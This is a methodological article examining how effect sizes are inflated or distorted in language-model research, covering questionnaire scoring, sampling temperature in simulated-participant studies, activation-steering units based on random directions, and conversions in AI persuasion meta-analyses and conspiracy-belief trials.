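The number of statements in a questionnaire also affects the effect size. Claude's answers to single Emotionality statements in Korean had SDs between 0.47 and 0.70, but its score, the average of 16 answers, had an SD of only 0.20. Averaging lets high and low answers cancel out. If k answers have the same SD and an average correlation of r with one another, then

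s_score = s_answer × √{[1 + (k − 1)r]/k}

Claude's typical SD for a single answer is 0.57 and its score SD is 0.20, which implies an average correlation between answers of only about 0.07. People's answers are more strongly correlated, because someone who is anxious about one thing tends to be anxious about others. Henry and colleagues report an internal consistency of 0.84 for Emotionality, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.25. Averaging the answers therefore reduces the SD to about 35% of its single-answer value for Claude and about 54% for people.

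Claude's average effect size in Korean is 0.71 for single statements, between 1.00 and 1.44 for the questionnaire's four facets (groups of four statements), and 2.04 for all 16 statements together. The average gap is 0.41 points at every level.

This difference between levels may explain some odd figures in the paper's robustness checks. Choi and colleagues argue that the Korean result does not depend on a few questions or on one formula. Emotionality is higher for the woman on all 16 statements and all four facets, and the alternative effect sizes they report are in the same direction. The table below gives the main and "pooled" effect sizes for each facet. The last two columns give the SD behind each effect size, calculated by dividing the raw gap by that effect size.

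| Facet | Raw gap | Main effect | "Pooled" effect | SD behind main | SD behind "pooled" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fearfulness | 0.496 | 1.441 | 0.805 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| Anxiety | 0.452 | 1.342 | 0.642 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| Dependence | 0.330 | 1.140 | 0.528 | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Sentimentality | 0.365 | 0.998 | 0.582 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

Pooling the women's and men's facet scores cannot produce these results. With 400 runs for each sex, the pooled SD can be at most 1.41 (√2) times the average of the two SDs, and it reaches that limit only if one sex's scores do not vary. But the SDs behind the "pooled" effects are 1.7 to 2.2 times those behind the main effects.

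These SDs look more like those of single answers, so the researchers may have used answer-level spreads by mistake. That would also explain why Dependence and Sentimentality swap places. Dependence ranks higher in the main column because its score-level SD is smaller, even though its gap is also smaller. When the two facets have nearly the same SD, Sentimentality ranks higher because its gap is larger. Averaging the effect sizes of the single statements also puts Sentimentality first, at 0.65 compared with 0.58 for Dependence. The match is not exact, because the SD of 0.70 for Anxiety is larger than that of any single Anxiety answer.

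The researchers may instead have pooled the facet scores of all the models and languages. They seem to have done something like this when comparing the two groups of models. The average "pooled" effect is 0.881 for the English-centric models and 0.213 for the East Asian ones, and dividing the average raw gaps by a single SD of 0.37 reproduces both numbers. But the same row gives 2.04 for Claude in Korean, which is correct with Claude's own pooled SD, whereas an SD of 0.37 would give 1.1. If both group averages were calculated with the same SD, their ratio of 4.14 is just the ratio of the raw gaps and adds no independent support.

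## Simulated participants and the temperature setting

Some researchers use language models in place of people in psychology experiments. They give a model the questions that human participants answered, collect hundreds of responses in each condition, and calculate an effect size as if each response came from a different person. The spread of those responses depends partly on the temperature setting, which the researchers choose.

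A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or symbol, and the sampling temperature, T, adjusts those probabilities before the model picks a word or symbol. If an answer has probability p at a temperature of 1, its probability at another temperature is proportional to p^(1/T). If answer A is three times as likely as answer B at a temperature of 1, it is nine times as likely at 0.5 and about 59,000 times as likely at 0.1. At zero, the model always gives its most likely answer. Lowering the temperature therefore usually makes the responses more alike, which shrinks the standard deviation in the denominator of the effect size.

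### Fourteen experiments at several temperatures

Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, measured how much temperature matters. They took 14 experiments from Many Labs 2, a project that repeated 28 published studies with large human samples. Nine of the 14 findings had replicated and five had not. The researchers gave the questions to Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2 7B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o, and collected 1,000 responses for each setup. They tested all four models at temperatures of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0, and all but GPT-4o at 1.5 as well.

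At the two lowest temperatures, 12 effects were larger than 4.0 in either direction, while none of the human replications exceeded 2.0. The largest effect, 21.6, came from GPT-4o in an experiment on whether people see a side effect as more intentional when it is harmful. The standard deviation used to calculate it was less than a twentieth of the difference between the two averages.

Most effects shrank as the temperature rose. In an experiment on how generous a gift seems, Qwen's effect went from −15.74 at a temperature of 0.1 to −1.84, −1.16 and then −0.79 at 1.5. But GPT-4o's effect in the side-effect experiment rose from 15.1 at 0.1 to 21.6 at 0.5, and was still 10.4 at 1.0.

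A few of the extreme figures cannot be ordinary standardized differences. In an experiment on child custody decisions, GPT-4o's effect at a temperature of 1.0 is −15.73, with a p-value of 0.79. With 1,000 responses, a difference of nearly 16 standard deviations would have a p-value of almost zero. The figure probably comes from a formula for yes-or-no choices, which can give huge values when one choice is very rare. One of the 12 large effects, Mistral's −11.45 in the same experiment, has the same problem.

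### Temperature and the average

Saynova and colleagues hypothesized that temperature affects only the variance of the answers, and they saw no other change when they inspected histograms. But three of their own results changed sign:

| Model and experiment | T = 0.1 | T = 0.5 | T = 1.0 | T = 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, tempting fate | no effect size | +0.18 | −0.17 | not run |
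| Llama, tempting fate | −4.42 | −0.21 | +0.17 | +0.24 |
| Mistral, gift generosity | no effect size | −0.11 | +0.10 | +0.22 |

Every effect in the table is statistically significant. The "tempting fate" experiment tests whether students expect the teacher to call on them more when they have not prepared for class. Human participants in the replication had an effect of +0.18. GPT-4o had the same effect at a temperature of 0.5 but an effect of the opposite sign at 1.0. A change in spread alone cannot reverse the sign, so the averages must have changed too.

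An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model answers a question on a scale from 1 to 5. At a temperature of 1, it gives the five answers with these probabilities:

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 5% | 10% | 70% | 10% | 5% |
| Treated | 25% | 20% | 5% | 45% | 5% |

The baseline answers are symmetrical around 3, so their average is 3 at every temperature. The treated average moves:

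| Temperature | Treated average | Raw difference | Baseline spread | Treated spread | Effect, pooled spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 3.99 | +0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.16 | +8.7 |
| 0.5 | 3.14 | +0.14 | 0.28 | 1.27 | +0.15 |
| 1.0 | 2.85 | −0.15 | 0.77 | 1.35 | −0.14 |
| 1.5 | 2.83 | −0.17 | 1.01 | 1.37 | −0.14 |

At a temperature of 0.1, the treated model almost always gives its most likely answer, 4, which is above the baseline. At 1.0, it also often answers 1 or 2, which lowers its average to below 3. At extremely high temperatures, all five answers become equally likely and the average returns to 3, the centre of the scale.

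The example also shows that a falling effect size is weak evidence that only the spread has changed. Between temperatures of 0.1 and 0.5, the effect size falls by a factor of 58. The raw difference shrinks about sevenfold and the pooled spread grows eightfold, so the two contribute almost equally. Saynova and colleagues' results tables list effect sizes and p-values but no averages, so readers cannot separate the two contributions in the real experiments.

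They asked Llama, Qwen and Mistral the questions one at a time and added each answer to the prompt for the next question. A change in temperature can therefore also affect the average by changing an early answer, which then influences the later ones.

*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) offers a correction for the way temperature shifts the average on ordered scales. The correction multiplies each temperature-adjusted probability by exp(βr), where r is the answer's position on the scale and β is chosen to keep the average where it was. In the invented example, the raw difference would stay at −0.15 at every temperature, and only the spread would change. The method requires the model's probabilities for each answer, which not every provider supplies.

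### When nearly all the answers are the same

At very low temperatures, a handful of responses can determine the effect size. In the invented example, with a temperature of 0.1 and 1,000 responses in each condition, the baseline responses will almost certainly all be 3, so dividing by the baseline spread is impossible. The treated responses will nearly all be 4, with about three exceptions. If only one treated response is a 1, the effect size using the pooled spread is 14.9, and if four are, it is 7.4. If there are no exceptions, which happens about 5% of the time, the effect size is undefined. This sensitivity may be why GPT-4o's largest effect came at a temperature of 0.5 rather than 0.1.

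Saynova and colleagues counted an undefined effect size as a failure to replicate. Under that rule, a model that answered 3 every time in one condition and 4 every time in the other would fail, but a single different answer would make the effect size very large and the result would count as a replication. At a temperature of 0.1, Mistral had a defined effect size for only five of the 14 experiments. It reproduced 22% of the findings that had held up in people, compared with 71% at a temperature of 1.0. At higher temperatures, the models began to give unusable answers, and at 1.5 only five experiments remained for each of Qwen and Mistral.

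Near-zero denominators also appear in tests that do not simulate people. Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, asked five models to sort 200 news articles into four topics, with up to eight worked examples in the prompt. They scored each model with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes missed and wrongly assigned articles in each topic. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.525 with no examples and 0.866 with two. They reported a Cohen's d of 10.98 for this gain, which implies a standard deviation of only about 0.03 (0.341/10.98).

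Dwivedi and Soni warn against taking 10.98 as a precise measurement. They attribute this effect size partly to near-zero variance when the prompt has no examples, because the model then fails very consistently. But their confidence interval is wider for that condition than for two examples. A likelier explanation is that they divided by the uncertainty in the overall score instead of the spread across articles. Their intervals imply standard errors of about 0.033 with no examples and 0.023 with two, close to the 0.03 they divided by.

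The Gemini results support this explanation. Gemini's d is 1.70, yet its p-value is 0.23. If the standard deviation were measured across 200 articles, a d of 1.70 would give a p-value far below 0.001. For Llama, scoring each article as right or wrong and treating F1 as roughly the share of correct answers gives a pooled standard deviation of about 0.43 and an effect size of about 0.8. That is still a large improvement, but the reported d of 10.98 would keep growing if the test had more articles.

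### Larger differences or narrower answers?

A simulated effect can exceed the human one because the raw difference is larger, because the answers vary less, or both. If each effect size uses its own group's spread, then

d_simulated / d_human = (raw difference_simulated / raw difference_human) × (s_human / s_simulated)

The second factor can be large. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compares simulated answers with those of people in the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values. The simulated answers varied less on every question and had only about 24% of the human variance, or 49% of the human standard deviation. A simulation that reproduced a human raw difference perfectly would therefore still give about twice the effect size. Both factors could apply in *Leveraging Interview-Informed LLMs to Model Survey Responses* (2025), where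 the models' average answers were more extreme than people's and their variances were much lower.

Dividing both differences by the human standard deviation, as in the gender-bias audit, removes the second factor. Some inflation remained after this step in *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026), which used GPT-4 to simulate 70 survey experiments that had 119,330 human participants. The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects but systematically overestimated their size.

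In *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) reanalysed 156 comparisons from that archive. GPT-4's predictions had only 10% less squared error than predicting no effect every time, but 66% less after the researchers rescaled them. The predictions and results were both in human standard deviations, so the narrow spread of the model's answers cannot explain the original error, and GPT-4's raw differences must have been too large.

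Other evidence is harder to divide between the two causes. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews a set of 156 simulated experiments in which models also overestimated human effects. Depending on the model, up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people were significant in the simulation. Significance tests also depend on the spread, so answers that vary too little can make even a small raw difference significant.

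Making simulated answers look more human does not necessarily correct the raw difference. *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) describes a way to choose among nine temperatures by matching the averages and standard deviations of human answers. That can correct the standard deviation in the denominator of the effect size, but Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, found that the realism of the answers was largely separate from the accuracy of the effects. They used three small models to simulate 59,508 participants in a climate experiment. The simulated answers were about as close to individual people's answers as the predictions of simple regression models were, but the simulated treatment effects were wrong by 8.7 to 9.4 percentage points, compared with 4.3 to 4.4 for the regressions. When Li and Ji picked the prompt that best matched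 individual answers, the error in the treatment effect grew in eight of nine cases.

### Newer models

The models that Saynova and colleagues tested are now old, and later results are less dramatic. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, Hoq and Weninger (2026) showed people and models news headlines with or without a label rating the headline's accuracy. The temperature was zero, but each prompt described a different participant, so the answers still varied. Of the variance in ratings that other factors left unexplained, the label accounted for about 0.3% in people, 0.2% in GPT-5.2 and 16.8% in the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B. With equal groups, these shares correspond to effect sizes of roughly 0.11, 0.09 and 0.90.

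Temperature may also matter less when the prompts describe many different people, because much of the spread then comes from the descriptions. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) reports results for GPT, Gemini and Grok at temperatures of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0. Averages moved by at most about 0.02 points on a four-point scale, and standard deviations changed only modestly. But a stable spread can still be wrong. Abels and colleagues found that even newer models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, gave much less varied answers than people did. In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026), no tested temperature produced a set of simulated respondents that covered the human population as well as a human sample would.

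Shao and colleagues ran the most direct recent test of whether simulated participants inflate effect sizes. They used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to simulate two experiments that told people how many others support action on climate change, and divided every difference by the human control group's standard deviation. In the two experiments, the message changed people's intentions to speak about the subject by 0.007 and 0.031 standard deviations, and simulated participants' intentions by 0.028 and 0.040. They detected no overestimation, and their 95% intervals ruled out any above 0.08 standard deviations. But the human effects were so small that a model predicting no change would also have passed their test of agreement.

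The message had a larger effect on what people believed about others' views, but Claude understated this effect. People's beliefs moved by 0.351 standard deviations and the simulated participants' by 0.065. Dividing by the simulation's own standard deviation could hide some of this gap, because Claude's answers may vary less than people's. If they had only 24% of the human variance, for example, Claude's effect size would rise to 0.13.

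The same researchers also simulated group discussions in which an AI facilitator helped members share information. They counted the facts that each group mentioned, so their comparison doesn't require dividing by a standard deviation. The facilitator added 2.9 facts in human groups, but only 1.0 in groups simulated with Claude. Without a facilitator, the simulated groups mentioned 27.2 of the 30 available facts, so a facilitator could have added at most 2.8.

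## Activation steering measured against random directions

Activation steering works on the long lists of numbers, called activations, that each layer of a model computes from text. To build a steering direction, researchers usually record the activations for two contrasting sets of text, such as instructions to take risks and instructions to avoid them, and subtract one set's average from the other's. They add the result to the activations while the model answers new questions. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, write the change at one layer as

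h′ = h + λv

where h is the model's activations, v is the direction and λ sets the strength. Directions can differ in length by orders of magnitude, so the same λ can be a slight nudge with one direction and a violent push with another. Some researchers therefore scale the direction to a length of one, written v̂, and use

h′ = h + ασv̂

Here σ is the SD of the model's ordinary activations along that direction, so a dose of α = 1 moves the activations by one SD. *IDEEA* (2026) gives a version of this formula for attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one word to another.

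This SD is calculated from activations and sets the unit of steering strength, while the SD used to standardize an effect size is calculated from scores. A study can therefore add "one SD" of steering and report an effect of "six SDs" without using the same unit for both.

### Nine directions for risk-taking

Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) scaled both in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*. They tested whether steering that makes a model describe itself as a risk-taker also makes it take risks. Steering requires access to a model's weights, so they used four models with downloadable weights: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Ministral-3-8B.

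Two tasks measured behaviour. In the Columbia Card Task, the model is told that some of 32 face-down cards carry a large penalty, and it chooses how many to turn over. In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, it chooses how many times to pump a balloon that earns money until it bursts. The questionnaires were the BFI-44, a personality inventory with no mention of risk, and the DOSPERT, on which respondents rate how likely they are to do 30 risky things.

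The researchers read the model's probabilities for each answer instead of sampling answers. Their card-task score is the log-odds of a risky choice, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of turning over more than half the cards to the probability of turning over half or fewer. Temperature doesn't affect this score, and repeated runs give identical results, so there is no run-to-run spread to divide by.

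The researchers steered each model towards risk and then away from it at the same dose, and called the difference between the two scores the swing. They did the same with eight random directions per model. The random-direction spread is the SD of those random swings, calculated separately for each model and test. The next table gives every effect as a multiple of this spread, which the paper calls a control SD.

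| Source of the direction | Methods | Median swing, behaviour | Median swing, questionnaires |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model's own choices in the task | 2 | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Instructions to take or avoid risks in the task | 2 | 6.2 | 6.9 (BFI), 33.4 (DOSPERT) |
| Descriptions of a risk-taking person | 3 | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Personality profiles without any mention of risk | 2 | 0.4 | 8.9 |

The researchers built the directions in the first row by splitting the card or balloon problems into halves by how much risk the model took, then comparing its activations in the two halves. These directions moved behaviour in all 16 combinations of method, model and task, but kept only 7% of their effect on the other task. Directions built from the two kinds of trait description moved behaviour in none of 40 combinations, but moved questionnaire answers in 31 of 40. An effect counted only if it went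 the intended way and was more than 3.5 control SDs from the random directions' average.

### Why divide by random swings?

Some models respond more than others to steering in any direction. On the card task, the swings from the nine methods had an SD of 0.16 log-odds in Ministral and 1.60 in Qwen, so a plain average over models would mostly describe Qwen. Random directions also moved Qwen much further than Ministral. Dividing each model's swings by the spread of its random-direction swings cut the gap between the most and least responsive models from 9.8-fold to 1.9-fold on the card task, from 7.1-fold to 2.9-fold on the balloon task, and from 3.7-fold to 1.6-fold on the BFI. Subtracting the average random swing would not have helped, because it was almost zero in every model.

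The division failed on the DOSPERT, widening the gap from 4.2-fold to 5.7-fold. Random directions moved Qwen the most on that questionnaire, but the steering methods moved Llama the most. Kocielnik and colleagues kept the unit for consistency and warn that DOSPERT results pooled across models, which include the 33.4 in the table, are the weakest in the study.

### What the unit rewards

An effect in control SDs depends on how well a model resists arbitrary disturbance. Suppose researchers steer two models that would each make a risky choice half the time without steering:

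| | Stable model | Sensitive model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random-direction spread (log-odds) | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Swing from steering (log-odds) | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Effect in control SDs | 20 | 10 |
| Risky choices when steered away from risk | 45% | 27% |
| Risky choices when steered towards risk | 55% | 73% |

Steering produces five times the raw swing in the sensitive model but half the effect size.

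The real models differ in the same way. On the card task, the SD of the methods' swings was 0.16 log-odds in Ministral and 1.60 in Qwen, which is about 12 and 23 times the random-direction spread. One control SD is therefore about 0.013 log-odds in Ministral and 0.070 in Qwen. A swing of 0.1 log-odds would count as an effect in Ministral (7.5 control SDs) but not in Qwen (1.4). For a model that starts at even odds, that swing is 2.5 percentage points.

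One of the own-choice directions moved Ministral by 21.3 control SDs on the card task. That is only about 0.28 log-odds, or a change from 46% to 54% for a model near even odds. The 21.3 is good evidence that the direction does something random directions do not, but the log-odds or the percentages show how much riskier Ministral became.

The control SD also changes with the steering strength, α. On the questionnaires, the spread across random directions grew five- to ninefold between α = 1 and α = 8. The questionnaire effect of the task instructions fell from 36.5 control SDs at α = 4 to 24.5 at α = 8 because the raw swings grew more slowly than that spread. Kocielnik and colleagues compared the raw swings with the effect of putting the same instructions in the prompt. For a direction built from statements such as "I intend to follow a gain-seeking strategy", the ratio of the swing to the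 prompt effect rose from 3.4 to 5.9 over the same increase in α.

Sometimes the outcome itself falls at high doses. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours and had another model score the results. The scores for the target behaviour typically rose at low doses and then fell, and the answers became less coherent. An effect plotted in control SDs can fall because the outcome declines like this or because the denominator grows, and the curve alone does not show which.

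### The results in raw log-odds

Within a given model and test, the effects of all the methods are divided by the same standard deviation, so changing it cannot change how the methods rank. The study's central claim needs a separate check because it compares behaviour with questionnaires, and the two have different standard deviations.

The own-choice directions and the trait descriptions differ sharply in both units. In raw log-odds, the own-choice directions moved behaviour 13.5 times as far as they moved questionnaire answers, while the trait descriptions moved it only 0.06 times as far. In control SDs, the ratios are 24.8 and between 0.05 and 0.11, respectively. Within one model, changing the questionnaire's unit multiplies both ratios by the same factor, so it cannot remove the more than 200-fold difference between them.

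That protection matters because raw log-odds also depend on how each test is scored. The BFI score adds up five trait scores, while the DOSPERT score averages five areas of life. The same shift towards risk on every item therefore changes the BFI score five times as much as the DOSPERT score.

The questionnaire effects also look smaller in raw log-odds. At α = 1, a direction built from descriptions of thrill-seekers had about 6% of the effect that the same descriptions had as a prompt. Across the methods that also had a prompt version, prompting typically moved the model 11 times as far as steering did. Directions built from trait descriptions clearly beat random directions on the questionnaires, but steering with them at α = 1 changed the answers only weakly.

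### Eight random directions per model

The researchers tested each of the eight random directions under four personas, such as a makeup artist or a software developer, which gave 32 swings. Swings from the same direction are related, so the researchers treated only the eight directions as independent. With eight normally distributed values, the true SD could plausibly be from 0.66 to 2.04 times the estimate. With 32 independent values, the range would still be 0.80 to 1.33 times the estimate.

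This uncertainty is large enough to affect comparisons between models. The own-choice direction moved Ministral by 21.3 control SDs and Llama by 41.1. Even if the raw swings were exact, uncertainty in the denominator means Ministral's effect could be anywhere from 10 to 32 and Llama's from 20 to 62, so the data don't establish that Llama responded more strongly in these units. The median of 42.1 is somewhat more reliable because it uses a separate denominator for each model and task.

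Uncertainty about the spread does not change the conclusion that the trait descriptions failed to move behaviour. If the true spread were at the bottom of its range, their median effect of 0.7 would rise only to about 1.1, which is still below the threshold of 3.5. That threshold also allows for the small number of random directions. With a very large number, it would be about 2.6.

More random directions would make the unit more precise, but the result would still depend on how researchers sample them. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) sampled random directions that matched the natural variation in a model's activations. They split each direction into two parts, the one to which the model's choice of answer letter is most sensitive and the rest. The first part shifted the answer probabilities about 50 times as much as the second, although it was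 less than half as long.

Random directions can also have almost no effect. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), they changed judged scores by about 0.007. Dividing by 0.007 would turn a change of 0.07 into an effect size of 10.

Outperforming a random direction is a weak test of a steering direction. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared directions of equal length. In Qwen, the direction built for the target task had an effect of 0.544, compared with 0.175 for a random direction, but three other structured directions had larger effects, from 0.612 to 0.665. In Llama, the target direction had an effect of 0.824, and none of the four comparison directions had an effect above 0.085.

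Kocielnik and colleagues ran a similar check with a direction built from the instructions "Always turn over many cards" and "Always turn over few cards", which don't mention risk. This direction shifted results on the card task about one and a half times as far as the direction built from a command to take maximum risks. After they removed this and other surface cues from the task-instruction directions, only 32% of the behavioural effect remained.

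### Inputs that move the wrong way

A swing is an average over many questions, and steering can push some of them in the opposite direction. Tan and colleagues found this in 2024 with 40 sets of two-option questions and two models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. They steered the models at several strengths on each question and fitted a line to the preference for the target answer. In many of the sets, almost half of the questions had negative slopes, which meant that steering had backfired. The position of the target answer explained part of the variation, because some directions worked better when that answer was A and others when it was B.

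Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built directions in seven ways and tested them on 36 sets of questions with Llama 2 7B. All seven moved the average towards the target behaviour, but steering moved the model away from it on about a third of the questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across sets. Steering was more reliable when the two groups of activations used to build the direction overlapped less. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, concludes that steering becomes unreliable when a single straight direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

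The spread of the paired changes reflects this disagreement between inputs, but the random-direction spread does not. If the changes follow a normal curve, the paired effect size determines the share of inputs that move the wrong way. A value of 0 means half do, 0.43 means a third, and 1.88 means 3%. The calculation can be badly wrong on real data, since Tan and colleagues often found two separate clusters of questions, sometimes on opposite sides of zero.

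Gao and colleagues use an index of this kind. Their models answered A, B or C to classify behaviour in a described situation as taboo, normal or expected. For each pair of situations, the researchers measured how far steering moved the score towards the target answer and subtracted the movement produced by a random direction of the same length. They divided the average difference by the SD of the differences across pairs, then averaged the results over models and types of comparison. The index was 4.94, and it varied only from 4.84 to 5.06 across five random directions. Subtracting a random direction's small effect makes an index much less sensitive to the choice of direction than dividing by a spread estimated from a few random directions does.

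The researchers warn that this index is "not a population-level Cohen effect size". Like other paired effect sizes, it measures how consistent a change is. When the models answered with the words themselves instead of letters, the index rose to 5.49, although the raw change was 2.85, compared with 4.62 for letters. The researchers advise against comparing the raw changes because the two formats are scored on different scales. The higher index therefore means that the word scores moved more consistently, but it doesn't show which format moved further.

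Steering can also shift answers consistently towards a letter rather than the intended meaning. Gao and colleagues kept the direction fixed and reassigned the letters, so that the target answer might be A instead of C. Across five reassignments, steering still moved the score towards the letter that had originally marked the target, by 3.00 to 4.13. Movement towards the intended meaning ranged from −0.97 to 2.18, where a negative value means movement away from it. When they swapped A and C, the index for the intended meaning averaged zero over 12 combinations of model and comparison. Between six and eight of the 12 were positive, depending on the random direction, so the average was zero because positive and negative values cancelled out.

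*Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) reports that steering at standard strengths had little effect on about a quarter of prompts. Multiplying the direction by 8 almost always changed the score, but often made the answers incoherent or off-topic.

Some directions in the risk-taking study also had the opposite of their intended effect. Two directions built from trait descriptions, meant to increase risk-taking, made Qwen more cautious on the card task from α = 2, and a third did so from α = 4. These reversals measured 3.6 to 6.9 control SDs. At α = 3 and above, directions built from trait descriptions made some models take more risks, almost always on the balloon task. The average behavioural effect of these directions stayed between 0.0 and 1.3 control SDs at every dose.

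## Persuasion trials with selected participants and mixed outcomes

In a persuasion trial, the language model is the treatment, and the spread in outcomes comes from differences in people's opinions. Researchers can change that spread before the trial starts by deciding who may take part. They also decide whether to record a rating or a yes-or-no action, and a review that combines both kinds of outcome has to convert them to one scale.

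### Twelve comparisons with human persuaders

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 effect sizes from seven studies that compared models with human persuaders, with 17,422 participants in total. The average Hedges' g was 0.02 in the models' favour, with a 95% interval from −0.048 to 0.093, so neither side had a clear advantage.

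The individual effects varied a lot, and about 76% of that variation was not due to sampling error. If each study's groups were equal in size, the interval and the participant numbers imply that the true effects had an SD of about 0.10. A model could therefore persuade clearly better than people in one setting and clearly worse in another.

Hölbling and colleagues tested whether the type of model, the topic, or the format (conversation or single message) explained the differences between studies. None of these made a significant difference alone. Together they accounted for 82% of the variance between studies, but that analysis estimated six numbers from 12 effects, and the researchers warn that it may fit noise. The effect for GPT-3 models was 0.06 smaller than for GPT-4 models when model type was analysed alone, but 0.22 larger when all three factors were included. No study tested both.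 All five GPT-3 effects came from single messages and all three Claude effects from conversations, so these data can hardly separate the effect of the model from that of the format.

The 12 effects also came from different kinds of outcome. Nine used five-point rating scales and two used 101-point scales. The other was the share of 708 quiz participants who complied with the persuader. Hölbling and colleagues cite standard conversion formulas without printing them. The usual one for two proportions is

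d = (√3/π) × ln{[p₁/(1 − p₁)] / [p₀/(1 − p₀)]}

where p₁ is the share who comply with the model and p₀ the share who comply with the human. The formula treats compliance as the visible part of a hidden scale of willingness, on which people comply if they are above some threshold. It assumes that willingness follows a logistic curve, which resembles the normal one, and that its spread is the same in both groups.

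If willingness to comply is more spread out in one group than the other, the formula can give a nonzero effect even when the averages are equal. Suppose willingness averages 0 in both groups and people comply if theirs is above 1. With an SD of 1 in the human persuader's group, 14% comply. With an SD of 2 in the model's group, 29% do, and the formula gives an effect of 0.50. If the threshold were −1, 86% would comply in the human persuader's group and 71% in the model's, and the effect would be −0.50. On a rating scale, a change in spread alone can't produce an effect or determine its sign.

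The starting rate also changes the effect size, because the standard deviation of a yes-or-no score depends on its average. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points. A rise from 45% to 55% converts to an effect size of 0.22, while a rise from 5% to 15% converts to 0.67. In the same paper, the effects on attitudes were 0.15 for support for the petition and 0.18 for support for the organization behind it. Across the persuasion methods, effects on attitudes were uncorrelated with effects on behaviour, which is a problem for any conversion that treats an act as a coarse measurement of an attitude.

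### Admitting only believers

Suppose a conversation lowers belief in a conspiracy theory by 10 points on a 100-point scale. If the trial includes only firm believers, whose ratings have an SD of 12, the effect size is 0.83. If ratings in the whole population have an SD of 30, dividing the same 10-point drop by that SD gives an effect size of 0.33.

The conversation can also widen the selected group's spread. People who all started near the top may end up anywhere from the top to the bottom. If individual changes have an SD of 20 and don't depend on the starting belief, the variances add:

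| | Only firm believers | Whole population |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline spread | 12 | 30 |
| Treated spread | √(12² + 20²) = 23.3 | √(30² + 20²) = 36.1 |
| Effect, baseline spread | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Effect, treated spread | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Log variability ratio | 0.66 | 0.18 |

The people change by the same amounts in both columns, but the spread nearly doubles in one and grows by a fifth in the other. Selection therefore distorts the measured change in spread as well as the effect size.

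The best-known trials of this kind are in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers excluded anyone who gave a rating below 50. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory over three rounds, while a control group talked with the model about something else. Belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first study and 12.3 points more in the second.

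The published effect sizes are 1.15 in the first study and 0.79 in the second. Both are based on the pooled SD from before the conversation, which must have been about 14.6 points in the first study and 15.6 in the second. The entry rule, which admitted only ratings of 50 or above, would produce SDs of about this size. Ratings spread evenly from 0 to 100 have an SD of 28.9, and removing those below 50 halves it to 14.4.

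The paper's text gives no SD for beliefs after the conversation, so the effect can't be calculated exactly in units of the treated group's SD, but the confidence interval sets an upper limit. In the first study, the interval ran from 13.8 to 19.7 points. With 774 people split 60/40 between treatment and control, an interval that wide implies an SD of about 20.5 in the final ratings of people who started with the same belief. If the treated group varied at least as much as the control group, its final SD was at least 20.5, and the effect was at most 0.82 instead of 1.15. The same calculation for the second study gives at most about 0.6 instead of 0.79.

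The widening is clearer in a smaller sample from another survey company, which had 101 participants and no control group. Belief fell by 10.99 points, an effect size of 0.53 when divided by the average of the SDs before and after. Among the 57 participants who started at 90 or above, belief fell by 12.25 points, an effect size of 0.80. Their fall was only 11% larger than the full sample's, but their effect size was 51% larger.

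The baseline ratings were between 90 and 100, so their SD can't be above about 5. The effect of 0.80 implies an average SD of 15.3, so the final SD must have been at least 21, whether one averages the SDs or the variances. The effect for these 57 people is therefore at least 2.4 using the baseline SD and at most 0.58 using the final SD. Some of the fall may have nothing to do with the model, because people who start near the top of a scale have little room to move up.

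All these figures come from the original analysis, which the researchers have since corrected. *Science* published an expression of concern in 2026. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the analysis had applied the screening rules inconsistently, and a code-merging error had added extra rows to the public dataset. The researchers reported that the corrected results matched the originals in direction, significance and approximate size. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan said that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own.

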